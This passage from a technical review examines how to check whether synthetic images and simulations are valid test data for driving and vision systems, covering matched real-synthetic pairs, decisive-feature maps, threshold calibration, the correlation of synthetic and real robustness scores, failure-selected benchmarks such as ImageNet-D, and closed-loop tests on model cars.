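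Cheng and colleagues found it difficult to control how many vehicles appeared in DALL-E 3's images and where. Their comparison divides each image into cells and checks whether a large object is present in the same cells of both images. If DALL-E 3 moves a car from the left lane to the right, the cells don't match even when the detector makes no mistake. The researchers therefore labelled the generated images by hand and compared only the share of nearby objects that the detector missed. Comparing these failure rates doesn't show whether the detector fails in the same scenes.

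### Tuning a generator to match the system

If a detector responds differently to the real and synthetic images, an engineer can adjust the generator until the responses agree, leaving the detector unchanged. Cheng and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. They look for the settings θ that minimise the total disagreement over all pairs:

Σ loss(S(f(x)), S(f(C_θ(x_s))))

C_θ is a filter applied to the finished synthetic image, so the method works even with a commercial generator whose inner workings are secret. The loss can be 1 for any disagreement and 0 otherwise, or it can count the objects on which the outputs differ.

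The filter adjusted contrast, brightness and sharpness, each at five levels from 0.8 to 1.2 times the original. For Faster R-CNN on the CARLA-style images, the worst of the 125 combinations gave 244 inconsistencies and the best gave 215, 12% fewer. One combination left the images unchanged, so the improvement over unfiltered images is at most 12%. It is probably smaller, since that combination is unlikely to have been the worst.

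The researchers also scored the filter on the same 90 pairs they used to choose it. Because they chose from 125 combinations, some of the best one's lead is probably due to luck. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the settings work on new scenes, and they planned to use separate test images in later work.

The best settings varied between detectors. On the CARLA-style images, FCOS did best with contrast raised to 1.2, and SSD300 with contrast lowered to 0.8. Comparing two detectors on images from a generator tuned for one of them may therefore favour that detector.

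A filter can also make the outputs agree without correcting the fault in the image. Suppose a generator draws road markings too faintly and a lane-detection network misses them. Raising the contrast of the whole image might let the network detect them, but it could make a shadow on the road look like a marking.

### The same output from different evidence

Safaei and colleagues give the example of a car that steers 20 degrees to the left in both images of a pair. In the real image, it steers left because there is a dog ahead. In the synthetic image, the network fails to detect the dog and reacts to a road sign beside it. The outputs agree, but the synthetic test could give the wrong result in a scene with a dog and no sign.

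To detect such cases, they search for the smallest change to an image that would change the system's output. The search looks for a mask, a small set of pixels to replace, and a model fills in the masked area with plausible content. If replacing one strip of road makes a network lose the lane, the mask covers that strip. Because the search is partly random, they average the masks from several runs. They then shrink the average to a grid of 16 × 16 squares and calculate the distance between the real and synthetic maps:

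d = (1/256) Σᵢ (M_real,i − M_syn,i)²

This distance depends on the size of the masks as well as their position. If the real mask fully covers 10 squares along the lane and the synthetic mask covers 10 squares of sky, 20 squares differ by 1, and d is 20/256, or 0.078. The masks don't overlap at all, yet this distance would pass the researchers' looser threshold for steering of 0.087.

The researchers used 2,126 pairs, each a KITTI photograph and its rendered copy from Virtual KITTI 2. The three systems were a network that predicts a steering angle and two parts of the driving network YOLOP, one that marks the drivable area and one that marks the lane lines. They used 1,701 pairs to set thresholds and tune the generator, and held out the other 425.

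The rank correlation between output agreement and decisive-feature distance was calculated on the held-out pairs. It would be −1 if pairs with higher agreement always had smaller distances.

| System | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | −0.208 | −0.40 to −0.01 |
| Drivable area | −0.088 | −0.28 to 0.11 |
| Lane lines | 0.133 | −0.08 to 0.33 |

The intervals are wider than they should be for 425 pairs. With n independent pairs, the interval around a weak correlation extends about 1.96/√(n − 3) on each side, which is 0.10 for n = 425. The published intervals extend about 0.20, which corresponds to 90 to 100 pairs. The researchers may have used only some of the pairs or allowed for the similarity between neighbouring video frames.

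The held-out pairs may also be similar to the pairs used for tuning. Safaei and colleagues say they split the data by scene, but the five drives in Virtual KITTI 2 have between 233 and 837 frames each, and no combination of whole drives adds up to the 425 held-out frames. Some of those frames must therefore come from drives that were also used for tuning.

They interpret the weak correlations as evidence that decisive features contain information that outputs lack. This may be right, but a map of random noise would also correlate weakly with the outputs.

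### One striking pair and the averages

The clearest example in the study by Safaei and colleagues is a drivable-area case. They tuned the generator to make the system's outputs on matched real and synthetic images more similar, and the output loss fell by 74%. However, the decisive-feature distance rose by 16%, from 0.541 to 0.630, meaning that the evidence behind those outputs became less similar.

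However, this result comes from a single pair, frame 750 of one drive. The loss is the share of the combined drivable area on which the two outputs disagree, and it fell from 1.7% to 0.4%. The outputs were almost identical to begin with, so the 74% reduction is a very small change. Tuning that included decisive features also increased the distance on this pair, though only to 0.577.

That second kind of tuning minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

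loss = L_image + β·L_output + λ·L_decisive

The table gives the average changes on the held-out pairs, compared with the untuned Virtual KITTI 2 images. Output agreement ranges from 0 to 1, and a negative change in distance is an improvement.

| System | Change in output agreement | Change in decisive-feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.178 | −0.064 |
| Drivable area | +0.208 | −0.025 |
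| Lane lines | +0.319 | −0.008 |

The outputs improved considerably, but the distance for lane lines fell by only 0.008, little more than 1% of the researchers' stricter threshold of 0.582. Tuning for output agreement alone reduced this distance slightly more. For steering, the initial average must have been at least 0.064, since a distance can't be negative, but 90% of the calibration pairs were below 0.064. A few extreme pairs may therefore account for much of the improvement.

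*Mechanism Parity*, a November 2026 study by the same group, did not reproduce the gain. It compared an untuned generator with nine tuned ones on 96 pairs, and none of the nine had a significantly smaller decisive-feature distance. The three generators tuned for steering produced visibly broken images. The researchers retrained the whole ControlNet, whereas in the first study they had adjusted only a few settings. They also changed the test pairs, so they cannot say which change was responsible for the different result. With 96 pairs, they could also have missed a modest improvement.

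The correlation for steering also changed sign, from −0.21 to +0.22, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. In the new study, pairs with better output agreement tended to have slightly less similar maps. The two studies used different generators and different methods of finding decisive regions, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that neither correlation should be assumed to hold for steering networks in general.

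### How far to trust the explanations

*Mechanism Parity* includes a useful test with a known answer. The researchers added a small patch to the top-left corner of the images, whose brightness encoded the steering angle. They trained one copy of the steering network to rely on the patch and another to rely on the road. On 60 new frames, they set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network, each scoring 0.66 out of 1.

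The copy that used the patch could therefore be identified from the maps but not from the outputs. In that copy, the patch area had 3.5 times the decisive weight expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times in the other copy. Its map was also 2.1 times as far from the original network's map as the other copy's map was.

This is good evidence that the method can detect a change in what a steering network relies on. But the researchers changed the network and kept the images the same, whereas a fidelity test changes the images and keeps the network the same. When they tried to plant misleading cues in synthetic images, the distance did not change significantly. They attribute this to the simplified technique they used to plant the cues. A test like the one with two copies also failed for the two YOLOP systems.

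The researchers also repeated the measurements with a second explanation method, which calculates how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The distances from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.87 for the drivable area, but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. An engineer who used the second method could therefore flag a very different set of steering images.

Repeated runs of the original method from different starting points gave similar maps, with average rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.93, so its results are fairly repeatable, but they aren't necessarily correct. When the researchers replaced all the steering network's weights with random numbers, the resulting map still had a correlation of 0.56 with the original. Part of the map must therefore come from the picture rather than from what the network has learned.

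The search can also miss its target. In *C-DFF*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) used a version that changes pixels directly to try to shift the output by 0.1. In 50 steering runs, the final output was typically 0.404 away from its target, so the search usually ended further from the target than it started. All 50 runs counted as valid because a run only had to finish without a numerical error. The search worked much better for the two YOLOP systems, with typical errors below 0.01.

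*Mechanism Parity* uses a stricter rule. It keeps the smallest change that achieves at least 80% of the intended shift, or the change with the largest shift if none reaches 80%. An engineer should record how many images fall short of 80% and leave them out of the comparison.

Computing time is a smaller problem than noise. In *Mechanism Parity*, computing a map takes about one second per image and system on one Nvidia L40 graphics processor. For 10,000 pairs and one system, that would be 20,000 maps, or about five and a half hours. Averaging several runs per image multiplies this time, as does using the maps during tuning, because each change to the generator requires new maps.

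The study also found that in 426 of 2,880 comparisons (14.8%), the image resembled its target and preserved the output but had a very different decisive map. If the two rankings had been unrelated, 13.5% would have met the same conditions by chance. Chance could therefore explain most of these cases, so an engineer should treat them as images to inspect rather than as faults.

To identify the objects involved, *C-DFF* divides each image into classes such as road, building and sky, and calculates the average decisive weight of each class. For steering, traffic signs and trucks had less weight in the rendered images than in the real ones, while terrain, walls and sky had more. An engineer could start by checking how the simulator draws signs, although the search often missed its target for steering.

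### Setting thresholds from pairs of real images

To interpret a distance of 0.06, an engineer needs to know how far apart two real images of the same scene would be. Safaei and colleagues suggest using the 95th percentile of the distances between matched real images as a threshold, but in their experiments they calculated it from real–synthetic pairs. As a result, 95% of the calibration pairs pass by definition, no matter how bad the generator is.

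The looser threshold for the drivable area was 0.699. If mask values range from 0 to 1, a pair could pass even if its masks had completely different values in two thirds of the squares. Such a threshold can show that a new version of a generator is worse than the old one, but not that either version is good.

To set a threshold from real images, the engineer needs pairs that differ about as much as an acceptable synthetic copy may differ from its original. Even a good copy might fail a threshold based on consecutive video frames, which are almost identical, while images from two visits to the same street would make the threshold too lenient because the traffic differs. KITTI's recording car had two colour cameras about half a metre apart, which captured the same traffic at the same moment. These pairs work well for a car detector, but the shift in viewpoint may slightly change the correct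 angle for a steering network.

The engineer then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the system on both images of each real pair and calculate the output and decisive-feature distances.
2. Take the 95th percentile of each distance as its threshold.
3. Calculate the same distances for real–synthetic pairs from other streets.
4. Compare the share above each threshold with 5%, the share expected if the synthetic image were as good as a second photograph.

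If 30% of the synthetic pairs are above the output threshold, the generator is clearly adding differences of its own. A result of 8% is harder to interpret because, with only 100 independent real pairs, the estimated 95th percentile could easily be the true 90th or 98th. A perfect generator might therefore have anywhere from 2% to 10% of its pairs above the threshold.

Thresholds may not carry over to other streets either. *C-DFF* sets them on three drives and tests them on two others. For the drivable area, the 90th percentile was 0.00040 on the first three drives and 0.00017 on the other two. A threshold from the first group would therefore be far too lenient for the second. (These distances are much smaller than the earlier ones because the maps record changes in pixel values instead of masks.)

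Synthetic images can also be as close to real images as real images are to each other and still be poor test data, if the distance measure ignores what matters. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) reports an example from roadside laser scanners. The researchers adjusted synthetic scans so that each grid cell contained about as many laser points as in real scans. The adjusted scans scored as well against real scans as real scans did against each other, although the researchers had not modelled any objects. Before relying on a distance threshold, an engineer can remove a nearby car from some real images and check that the distance rises above the threshold.

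### When there is no matching real image

When a stress test adds synthetic snow to an image of a clear street, there is no matching real image of that street in snow. Comparing the system's responses to the snowy image and the clear original doesn't measure fidelity, because real snow should also change the response. By that comparison, a generator whose snow never affected the system would appear perfect.

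The engineer can still measure the harm that the editor does by itself. One way is to request a change that shouldn't matter to the detector, such as slightly different clouds, and compare the detector's responses to the edited and original photographs. If the detector misses the parked car in the photograph with different clouds, the snow may not be the cause of the miss in the snowy version. If it finds the car, that is weaker evidence that the snow is the cause, because adding snow changes much more of the picture and gives the editor more chances to damage the car.

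To check the snow itself, the engineer can pair real snowy photographs from elsewhere with synthetic copies made by a generator that follows their edges or depth. The engineer can use some pairs to set the thresholds and tune the generator, and the rest to count missed failures and false alarms, keeping all images of a street in the same group. The settings then stay fixed for the stress test, because adjusting them after seeing the results may make the test show whatever the engineer expected.

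Safaei and colleagues' tuning method fits this procedure because it needs real images only during training. After training, a network chooses the generator's settings from the synthetic image and the scene description. But their synthetic images had the same weather as the original KITTI drives, so the experiments do not show whether the tuned settings would help with snow.

Decisive regions can help explain individual failures. When the detector misses the parked car in the snowy image, the engineer can search for the smallest change that makes it find the car again. If that change removes snow from the car's roof and windows, the miss may reflect a real weakness in the detector. If it repairs a smear on the bumper, the editor is the more likely cause. Because the explanation methods disagree so much, the engineer should try more than one and then look at the image.

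It also helps to generate the same snowy street ten times with different random seeds. If the detector misses a parked car in only one version, the cause is probably some detail of that image. Missing it in all ten suggests a more general problem, but the image editor could be introducing the same error each time, so the engineer still needs to test the detector on photographs of parked cars in real snow.

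## Testing whether synthetic robustness scores predict real ones

Matched pairs show how one system responds to particular scenes. An engineer choosing between five car detectors may simply want to know whether the one that does best on synthetic snow also does best on real snow. A synthetic test has *predictive validity* if its scores predict the scores that the same models get on real data. To measure it, the engineer runs several models on the synthetic test and on difficult real data, then compares the models' rankings and scores on the two.

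### Ranking and level

Suppose the five detectors have these error rates:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on synthetic snow | 10% | 14% | 20% | 25% | 31% | 20% |
| Error on real snow | 22% | 18% | 30% | 41% | 39% | 30% |
| Synthetic rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Real rank | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). With n models and a difference d between each model's two ranks, and no ties, it is:

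ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Four of the detectors differ by one rank between the synthetic and real tests, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The synthetic ranking is mostly right, but the synthetic test understates the mean error by 10 percentage points. Spearman's correlation doesn't measure this difference, because adding 10 points to every synthetic score would leave the ranks unchanged. Nor would adding 10 points make each synthetic score match the real one, since the gaps range from 4 points for B to 16 for D.

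An engineer who picks the detector with the best synthetic score gets A, which makes more errors on real snow than B. A correlation of 0.8 is also weak evidence with only five detectors. Of their 120 possible orders, 8 give a correlation of at least 0.8, so a synthetic test unrelated to real performance would do this well about 7% of the time.

Many studies instead report Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. It is 0.90 here, and it also would not change if every synthetic score were too high or too low by the same amount.

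### Does robustness to corruptions carry over?

ImageNet-C, the best-known synthetic robustness benchmark, alters ImageNet photographs with 15 rule-based corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and snow, each at five strengths. In 2020, two research groups reached opposite conclusions about whether high scores on it predict robustness on real images.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test settings. Their real test sets included ImageNetV2, a newly collected replica of the ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes. They argued that raw scores are misleading because a model that scores higher on ordinary photographs tends to score higher on other test sets too. On ImageNetV2, accuracy on the original test set predicted the scores of standard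 models almost perfectly.

They therefore measured *effective robustness*, the accuracy beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict:

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is accuracy on ordinary photographs, acc₂ is accuracy on the difficult ones, and β is a curve fitted to 78 standard models. Suppose standard models with 80% accuracy on ordinary photographs usually get 68% on the difficult ones, and those with 90% usually get 79%. A model that scores 80% on ordinary photographs and 75% on the difficult ones then has an effective robustness of +7 points. One that scores 90% and 76% has −3, although its accuracy on the difficult photographs is higher.

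Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness on the synthetic and real tests for models outside the standard group. Effective robustness to corruptions had a Pearson correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and for adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05. The correlation for corruptions was higher on still frames from two video collections (0.61 and 0.52), but there was none on ObjectNet (−0.01).

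Results for single corruptions depended on details that have little to do with the real world. The correlation between brightness scores and ObjectNet scores was 0.11 when the altered images went straight to the model and 0.48 when they were first saved to disk, which can add JPEG compression.

Improving a model's synthetic score may not improve its real one, even if the two are strongly correlated. One model trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1% of accuracy under that corruption, compared with 12% for an ordinary model. On neighbouring video frames, it lost 18% and the ordinary model lost 19%.

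In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) made a more direct comparison by testing ten models on 1,000 blurry photographs collected from Flickr and on ImageNet-C's four types of artificial blur. Nine of the models were versions of the ResNet-50 network, most of them trained with extra techniques. For example, AugMix trains a model on images altered by random combinations of simple changes, and DeepAugment trains it on images distorted by another network. The table gives error rates for six of the ten models.

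| Model | Ordinary photographs | Artificial blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| with speckle noise | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| with AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| with adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-152 (larger) | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |

Across all ten models, the published figures give a Spearman correlation of about 0.95 between error rates on artificial blur and on real blur. Error rates on ordinary photographs have a correlation of only about 0.47 with those on real blur, so the artificial blur test adds information to the ordinary one. Any synthetic test should have to predict real results better than the ordinary scores do, since an engineer already has those scores.

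The average error was also close, at 59.5% for artificial blur and 57.0% for real blur. But the best training method, which combined DeepAugment and AugMix, cut the error by 20 percentage points on artificial blur and only 7 on real blur. An engineer could rely on the artificial test to choose this method, but not to predict how much it would help.

### Why the two conclusions differ

Hendrycks and colleagues compared models' scores on artificial blur with their scores on real blur, whereas Taori and colleagues mostly compared scores on a mixture of synthetic corruptions with scores on real changes that nobody had tried to simulate. A model can become more robust to noise and fog without becoming more accurate on a new collection of clear photographs.

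Hendrycks and colleagues found the same limit when they tested other kinds of change. A network trained on storefront photographs from North America had an error rate of 27.2% on North American photographs and 56.7% on French ones. The best of four training techniques reduced the error rate on the French photographs only to 55.4%.

The two groups also used different statistics and models. Hendrycks and colleagues compared raw error rates, but most of their models had similar scores on ordinary photographs, so general ability explains little of the blur result. Taori and colleagues tested far more models, of many kinds. When they added the Hendrycks group's collection of paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, its correlation with the corruption results was 0.35 across all models but 0.76 among those using robustness techniques other than adversarial training. The evidence from both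 groups fits a narrower claim, that a synthetic test can predict performance under the particular change it imitates, though this has to be shown separately for each change.

### Artificial weather and real weather

The closest evidence for the snowy street comes from Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues' *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025). They tested segmentation networks all trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in ordinary weather. They applied the 15 corruptions to Cityscapes images at the middle strength, because earlier work had found the weakest setting too weak and the strongest too strong. They then ran the same networks on ACDC's real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night.

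The score was mean intersection over union, the overlap between the predicted and correct areas divided by their combined area, averaged over classes such as road and car. These are the Pearson correlations:

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

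Artificial snow predicted the results on real snow well, even though people could easily tell the two apart. Artificial fog predicted the results on real fog poorly, and frost, which overlays a translucent picture of ice on the image, predicted them better. A corruption is therefore not always a good test for the condition it is named after. The low figure for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter.

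Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers don't need to photograph difficult conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark, repeats this argument. But Agnihotri and colleagues' own results for fog and night contradict it, and without ACDC's real photographs, nobody could have known which corruptions would fail as proxies.

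The correlations are also uncertain. The study lists 26 combinations of network design and size for Cityscapes. If these were independent models, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.72 to 0.94 for snow and −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. Many of the models are closely related, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

The networks range from a 2015 design to much stronger ones from 2023, and the study doesn't control for their scores on clear images. Some of the correlation for snow may therefore reflect general ability, although that evidently wasn't enough to produce a high correlation for fog. The study also measures only how synthetic and real scores vary together, not how close they are, so the engineer can't use it to predict the error rate on a snowy street.

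### Evidence from 2026

The most thorough recent test of whether synthetic scores predict real ones is in face recognition. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested how well 24 models could tell whether two images showed the same person, using 12 synthetic and 7 real test sets. The best synthetic sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.87 with real results across four error measures and all the real sets. The worst, ControlFace10k, averaged −0.52, so it tended to rank better models lower. ControlFace10k was one of only two sets in the comparison designed for testing.

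The other was SynMulti-PIE, which shows why an engineer should check more than one statistic. On one error measure, its Pearson correlation with the real sets was 0.85, but its Spearman correlation was −0.10. This can happen when a few very weak models fail on every test, which raises the Pearson correlation even though the order of the good models is close to random.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues also compared the real test sets with each other. Real tests don't rank models identically, so a synthetic test shouldn't be expected to reach a correlation of 1. MorphFace and Vec2Face agreed with the real sets almost as well as the real sets agreed with each other. Resemblance to real images poorly predicted which synthetic set would do best. CemiFace had a better Fréchet distance than Vec2Face, but its Spearman correlation was only 0.65.

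There is less evidence for current vision-language models. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *ObsDriveBench* that driving benchmarks for these models mostly use standard conditions or synthetic corruptions, and they provide real bad-weather data instead. *GWMDriveVLA* (November 2026), a benchmark of models that turn camera images and language into driving plans, illustrates this problem. It ranks 11 models under each of nine corruptions and uses Kendall's tau to compare each ranking with the one on clean images. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in reversed order.

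Under artificial snow, 17 of the 55 pairs changed order, which gives a tau of 0.38. One model rose from seventh place to second, and another fell from sixth to last. The benchmark's developers take this as evidence that the corruptions measure robustness that clean scores do not reveal. They may be right, but the ranking would also change if the snow effect itself happened to confuse certain models. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require ranking the models on real snow.

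*WeatherReasonSeg* (Du, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on both synthetic weather and real bad-weather photographs from ACDC. The models must mark the object in an image that a question describes indirectly. On the clean images to which the researchers added synthetic weather, two models that reason about the question scored 53.6 and 60.8, while Grounded-SAM, which mainly matches words to objects, scored 26.0. On the real photographs, the reasoning models scored only about half as high as the matching approach. This reversal may have little to do with weather, because the scenes and the style of question also changed. To isolate the effect of weather, the researchers would need to ask the same kinds of question about ACDC's clear-weather views.

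Another difficulty is that stronger corruption may not always lower the score. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found that mild corruption could raise the accuracy of the 13 models they tested. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that scores always fall as severity rises. Training against adversarial attacks may not help with real images. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, report that versions of CLIP made robust to such attacks can be more vulnerable to naturally difficult images, which is consistent with the older result from Taori and colleagues.

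Synthetic scores can be lower or higher than real ones. *What's in Common?* (2025) reports that synthetic scenes were generally harder than real ones for multimodal models. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a classifier trained on images from the generator Flux was right on 95.5% of new Flux images but only 19.3% of real photographs. A model trained on a generator's images should therefore not be tested on images from the same generator. Synthetic tests can also give misleading results about safeguards. In *VisualLeakBench* (2026), an instruction meant to stop Gemini 3 Flash from revealing personal information had no effect on synthetic images of sticky notes, but the model leaked nothing in 24 real photographs.

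### ImageNet-D

The synthetic test sets discussed so far mostly contain whatever the generator or corruption produced. Some benchmarks, such as *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), instead keep only images on which models fail.

ImageNet-D used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate images of objects from 113 categories in unusual settings. Each prompt combined an object with one of 468 backgrounds, 47 textures or 32 materials, as in "a backpack in the wheat field". The object named in the prompt became the label. A large version of CLIP recognised about 94% to 96% of these images, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs.

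To make the test harder, the researchers kept only images that four models, three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50, all got wrong. They call these *surrogate* models because their failures stand in for those of models not yet tested. Graduate students checked the labels first. Then 679 crowdworkers were asked whether they could recognise the named object in the image and whether the object shown could be used as the named object. The researchers used hidden control images to identify careless workers. The workers' agreement was 91.09% on a sample.

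The final set has 4,835 images, at most about 4% of those generated. Zhang and colleagues tested 25 models on it, and accuracy fell sharply:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 12.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7% | 9.3% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 68.0% | 21.9% |
| LLaVa | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% |

The last two models can't be compared directly with the others. They answer in free text, so the researchers gave them only two options, the correct category and the wrong category that CLIP ranked most likely. Guessing would score 50%, so LLaVa did no better than chance.

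CLIP's error rate on the whole pool was about 5%, and the researchers then discarded the images that the surrogates got right, so the drops do not measure how often models fail on unusual backgrounds. A developer can set the error rate of such a test to almost any level by choosing how many surrogates must fail on an image for it to be included.

### How selecting on failure collects defects

If the prompt asks for a spatula and the generator draws a ladle, every good model will answer "ladle", and the test will count every answer as a failure. Selecting images on which several models fail therefore raises the share of images the generator got wrong.

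Suppose a generator draws the wrong object in 2% of 100,000 images, and all four surrogates fail on 95% of those images and on 2% of the correct ones.

| | Generated | All four models fail | Left after human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 2,000 | 1,900 | 190 |
| Correct object | 98,000 | 1,960 | 1,960 |
| Share with wrong object | 2% | 49% | 9% |

Selection raises the share of wrong labels from 2% to 49%. In the last column, which assumes that people catch nine in ten of the wrong objects and reject no correct ones, the share is still more than four times its starting value. People who check selected images therefore need to be much more accurate than those who check a random sample. Participants in Riccio and Tonella's study could name the object themselves. The ImageNet-D workers saw the intended category before answering, which makes it easier to accept a doubtful object.

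Zhang and colleagues show that images chosen with the surrogates also lower the accuracy of models not used in the selection, and that adding surrogates lowers it further. The images therefore do not exploit a quirk of one surrogate. Some could still be defective, because new models would also be marked wrong on a ladle labelled "spatula".

The ImageNet-D paper also reports a partial control that used real ImageNet photographs selected in the same way. On these, CLIP scored 11.1%, LLaVa 41.4% and MiniGPT-4 65.2%, all lower than on ImageNet-D. Selection alone can therefore produce drops this large. But the control doesn't measure how many ImageNet-D failures come from the generator, and some of the selected photographs are probably mislabelled in ImageNet.

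Another experiment in the ImageNet-D paper suggests that the generator does affect scores. After further training on generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly, a small network gained 19.3 points of accuracy on ImageNet-D but only 4.6 on the real photographs in ObjectNet. Some of ImageNet-D's difficulty may therefore come from unfamiliarity with Stable Diffusion's images, though the network may also have learned to handle the unusual backgrounds.

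Selection can also distort the ranking of models. ImageNet-A consists of real photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among the strongest models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. The jump occurs at ResNet-50's accuracy, so it reflects how the set was made more than it reflects robustness.

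### A control that separates the causes

An engineer who has collected the worst failures from a generator can find out what caused them by retesting the same combinations of object and setting, such as a plunger on a badminton court. The engineer generates new images of each combination with different random seeds and keeps all of them, whether or not the models fail. Someone then photographs a sample of the combinations. The models under test should not be ones that were used to select the original failures.

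| Cause of the original failures | New generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| A defect in one particular image | Models mostly succeed | Models mostly succeed |
| The generator can't draw the combination properly | Models fail | Models mostly succeed |
| The models have a real weakness | Models fail | Models fail |

Human checkers should name the main object in each new image without seeing the prompt. The engineer should mix in images that the models got right, so that the checkers can't guess which ones are suspect. This gives a defect rate for both the suspect images and the ones the models got right.

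Models fail on some photographs of anything, so the engineer also photographs combinations drawn at random from the whole pool, using the same camera and objects, for comparison. If the models fail on 30% of the selected combinations and 28% of the random ones, the selected combinations are barely harder in reality, however low the scores on the generated images were. If the figures are 60% and 28%, the selected combinations are hard in reality too.

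## Testing whether simulated failures recur on physical vehicles and robots

Unlike a car detector, a steering network affects the next image it receives, because its output moves the car and the camera with it. Tests on single images can't show whether small errors will build up from one frame to the next or whether the network will correct them.

Suppose a flaw in the synthetic images makes the car drift 2 centimetres to the left in every frame. Suppose also that the network corrects a share k of the car's distance from the centre line in every frame. The distance e then changes from one frame to the next as follows:

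eₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)·eₜ + 2

If a steering network's error moves a car 2 centimetres sideways per frame, the car's path depends on k, the fraction of its distance from the lane centre that the network corrects per frame. If k is 0.2, the car settles 2/0.2 = 10 centimetres off centre, which is harmless. But a network that learned only from images taken near the centre line may not react to being off centre at all. In that case k is 0, and at 20 frames per second the car is a metre off centre after 2.5 seconds. Both networks get the same score on recordings from the middle of the lane, because they make the same small error there.

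In a closed-loop test, the system's actions affect what it senses next. Engineers run such tests with different mixtures of real and simulated parts:

| Test | Sensor data | Vehicle | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed recording | Real, recorded earlier | None | No |
| Full simulation (software-in-the-loop) | Simulated | Simulated | Yes |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated | Real | Yes |
| Mixed reality | Real, with virtual objects added | Real | Yes |
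| Fully physical | Real | Real | Yes |

In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car drives around an empty hall or track while its software receives images from a simulator. A tracking system measures the car's position and moves the simulated camera to match.

### An early comparison with a model car

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a fully physical test with a full simulation. They used a Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car, on an 11-metre indoor track, and built a virtual copy of both. Three types of steering network had to keep the car on the road while a program corrupted the live camera images with noise, blur, artificial weather and other effects. The three networks, 19 corruptions and five strengths gave 285 combinations, and they ran one lap of each in the simulator and one on the track.

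Each run was scored on whether the car left the road, how early it did so, and whether it recovered. The scores were the same in 58% of the combinations, worse on the real track in 27%, and worse in the simulator in 15%. This comparison is strict, because two runs that both ended off the road count as different if the car left it at different points. If we count only whether the car failed, the published figures imply that the simulator and the real track agreed in roughly 85% of cases.

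Simulated failures predicted real outcomes much more reliably than simulated successes did. About 18 of nearly 200 simulated failures were false alarms, while 25 of the 86 simulated successes that the researchers followed up ended in failure on the real track. These proportions depend on how harsh the corruptions were, and here they made most runs fail in both settings.

Under adversarial attacks, by contrast, results were worse in the simulator than on the real track in 16 of 36 combinations, and better in none. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the noise in real images weakens the attacks.

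In normal driving, before any corruptions were added, the distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between simulator and track, but the car's position on the road differed for all three networks. Comparing only the steering angles would have made the simulator seem accurate.

The study is seriously limited as a test of fidelity because the researchers trained separate networks for the simulator and the real car. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences between the networks rather than from the simulated images or physics.

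They also looked for a way to avoid some of the physical tests. For each simulated success, they measured how much the network's steering prediction varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. Repeating only the runs with above-median variation would have avoided 44 of the 86 physical tests, but missed 4 of the 25 real failures, or 16%. They report this as 5% because they divide by all 86 runs.

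### The same software in four kinds of test

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) removed this limitation by running the same driving software in every kind of test. They again used a Donkey Car, now with a depth sensor as well as a camera. Motion-capture cameras tracked its position to within a millimetre.

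The car ran one of two driving systems. The end-to-end system is a single network that turns a camera image into driving commands. The researchers trained it on 50 laps of real driving, in which the car followed the centre line and swerved around obstacles. The modular system uses separate parts to group the depth sensor's measurements into obstacles, plan a path around them, and steer along the path.

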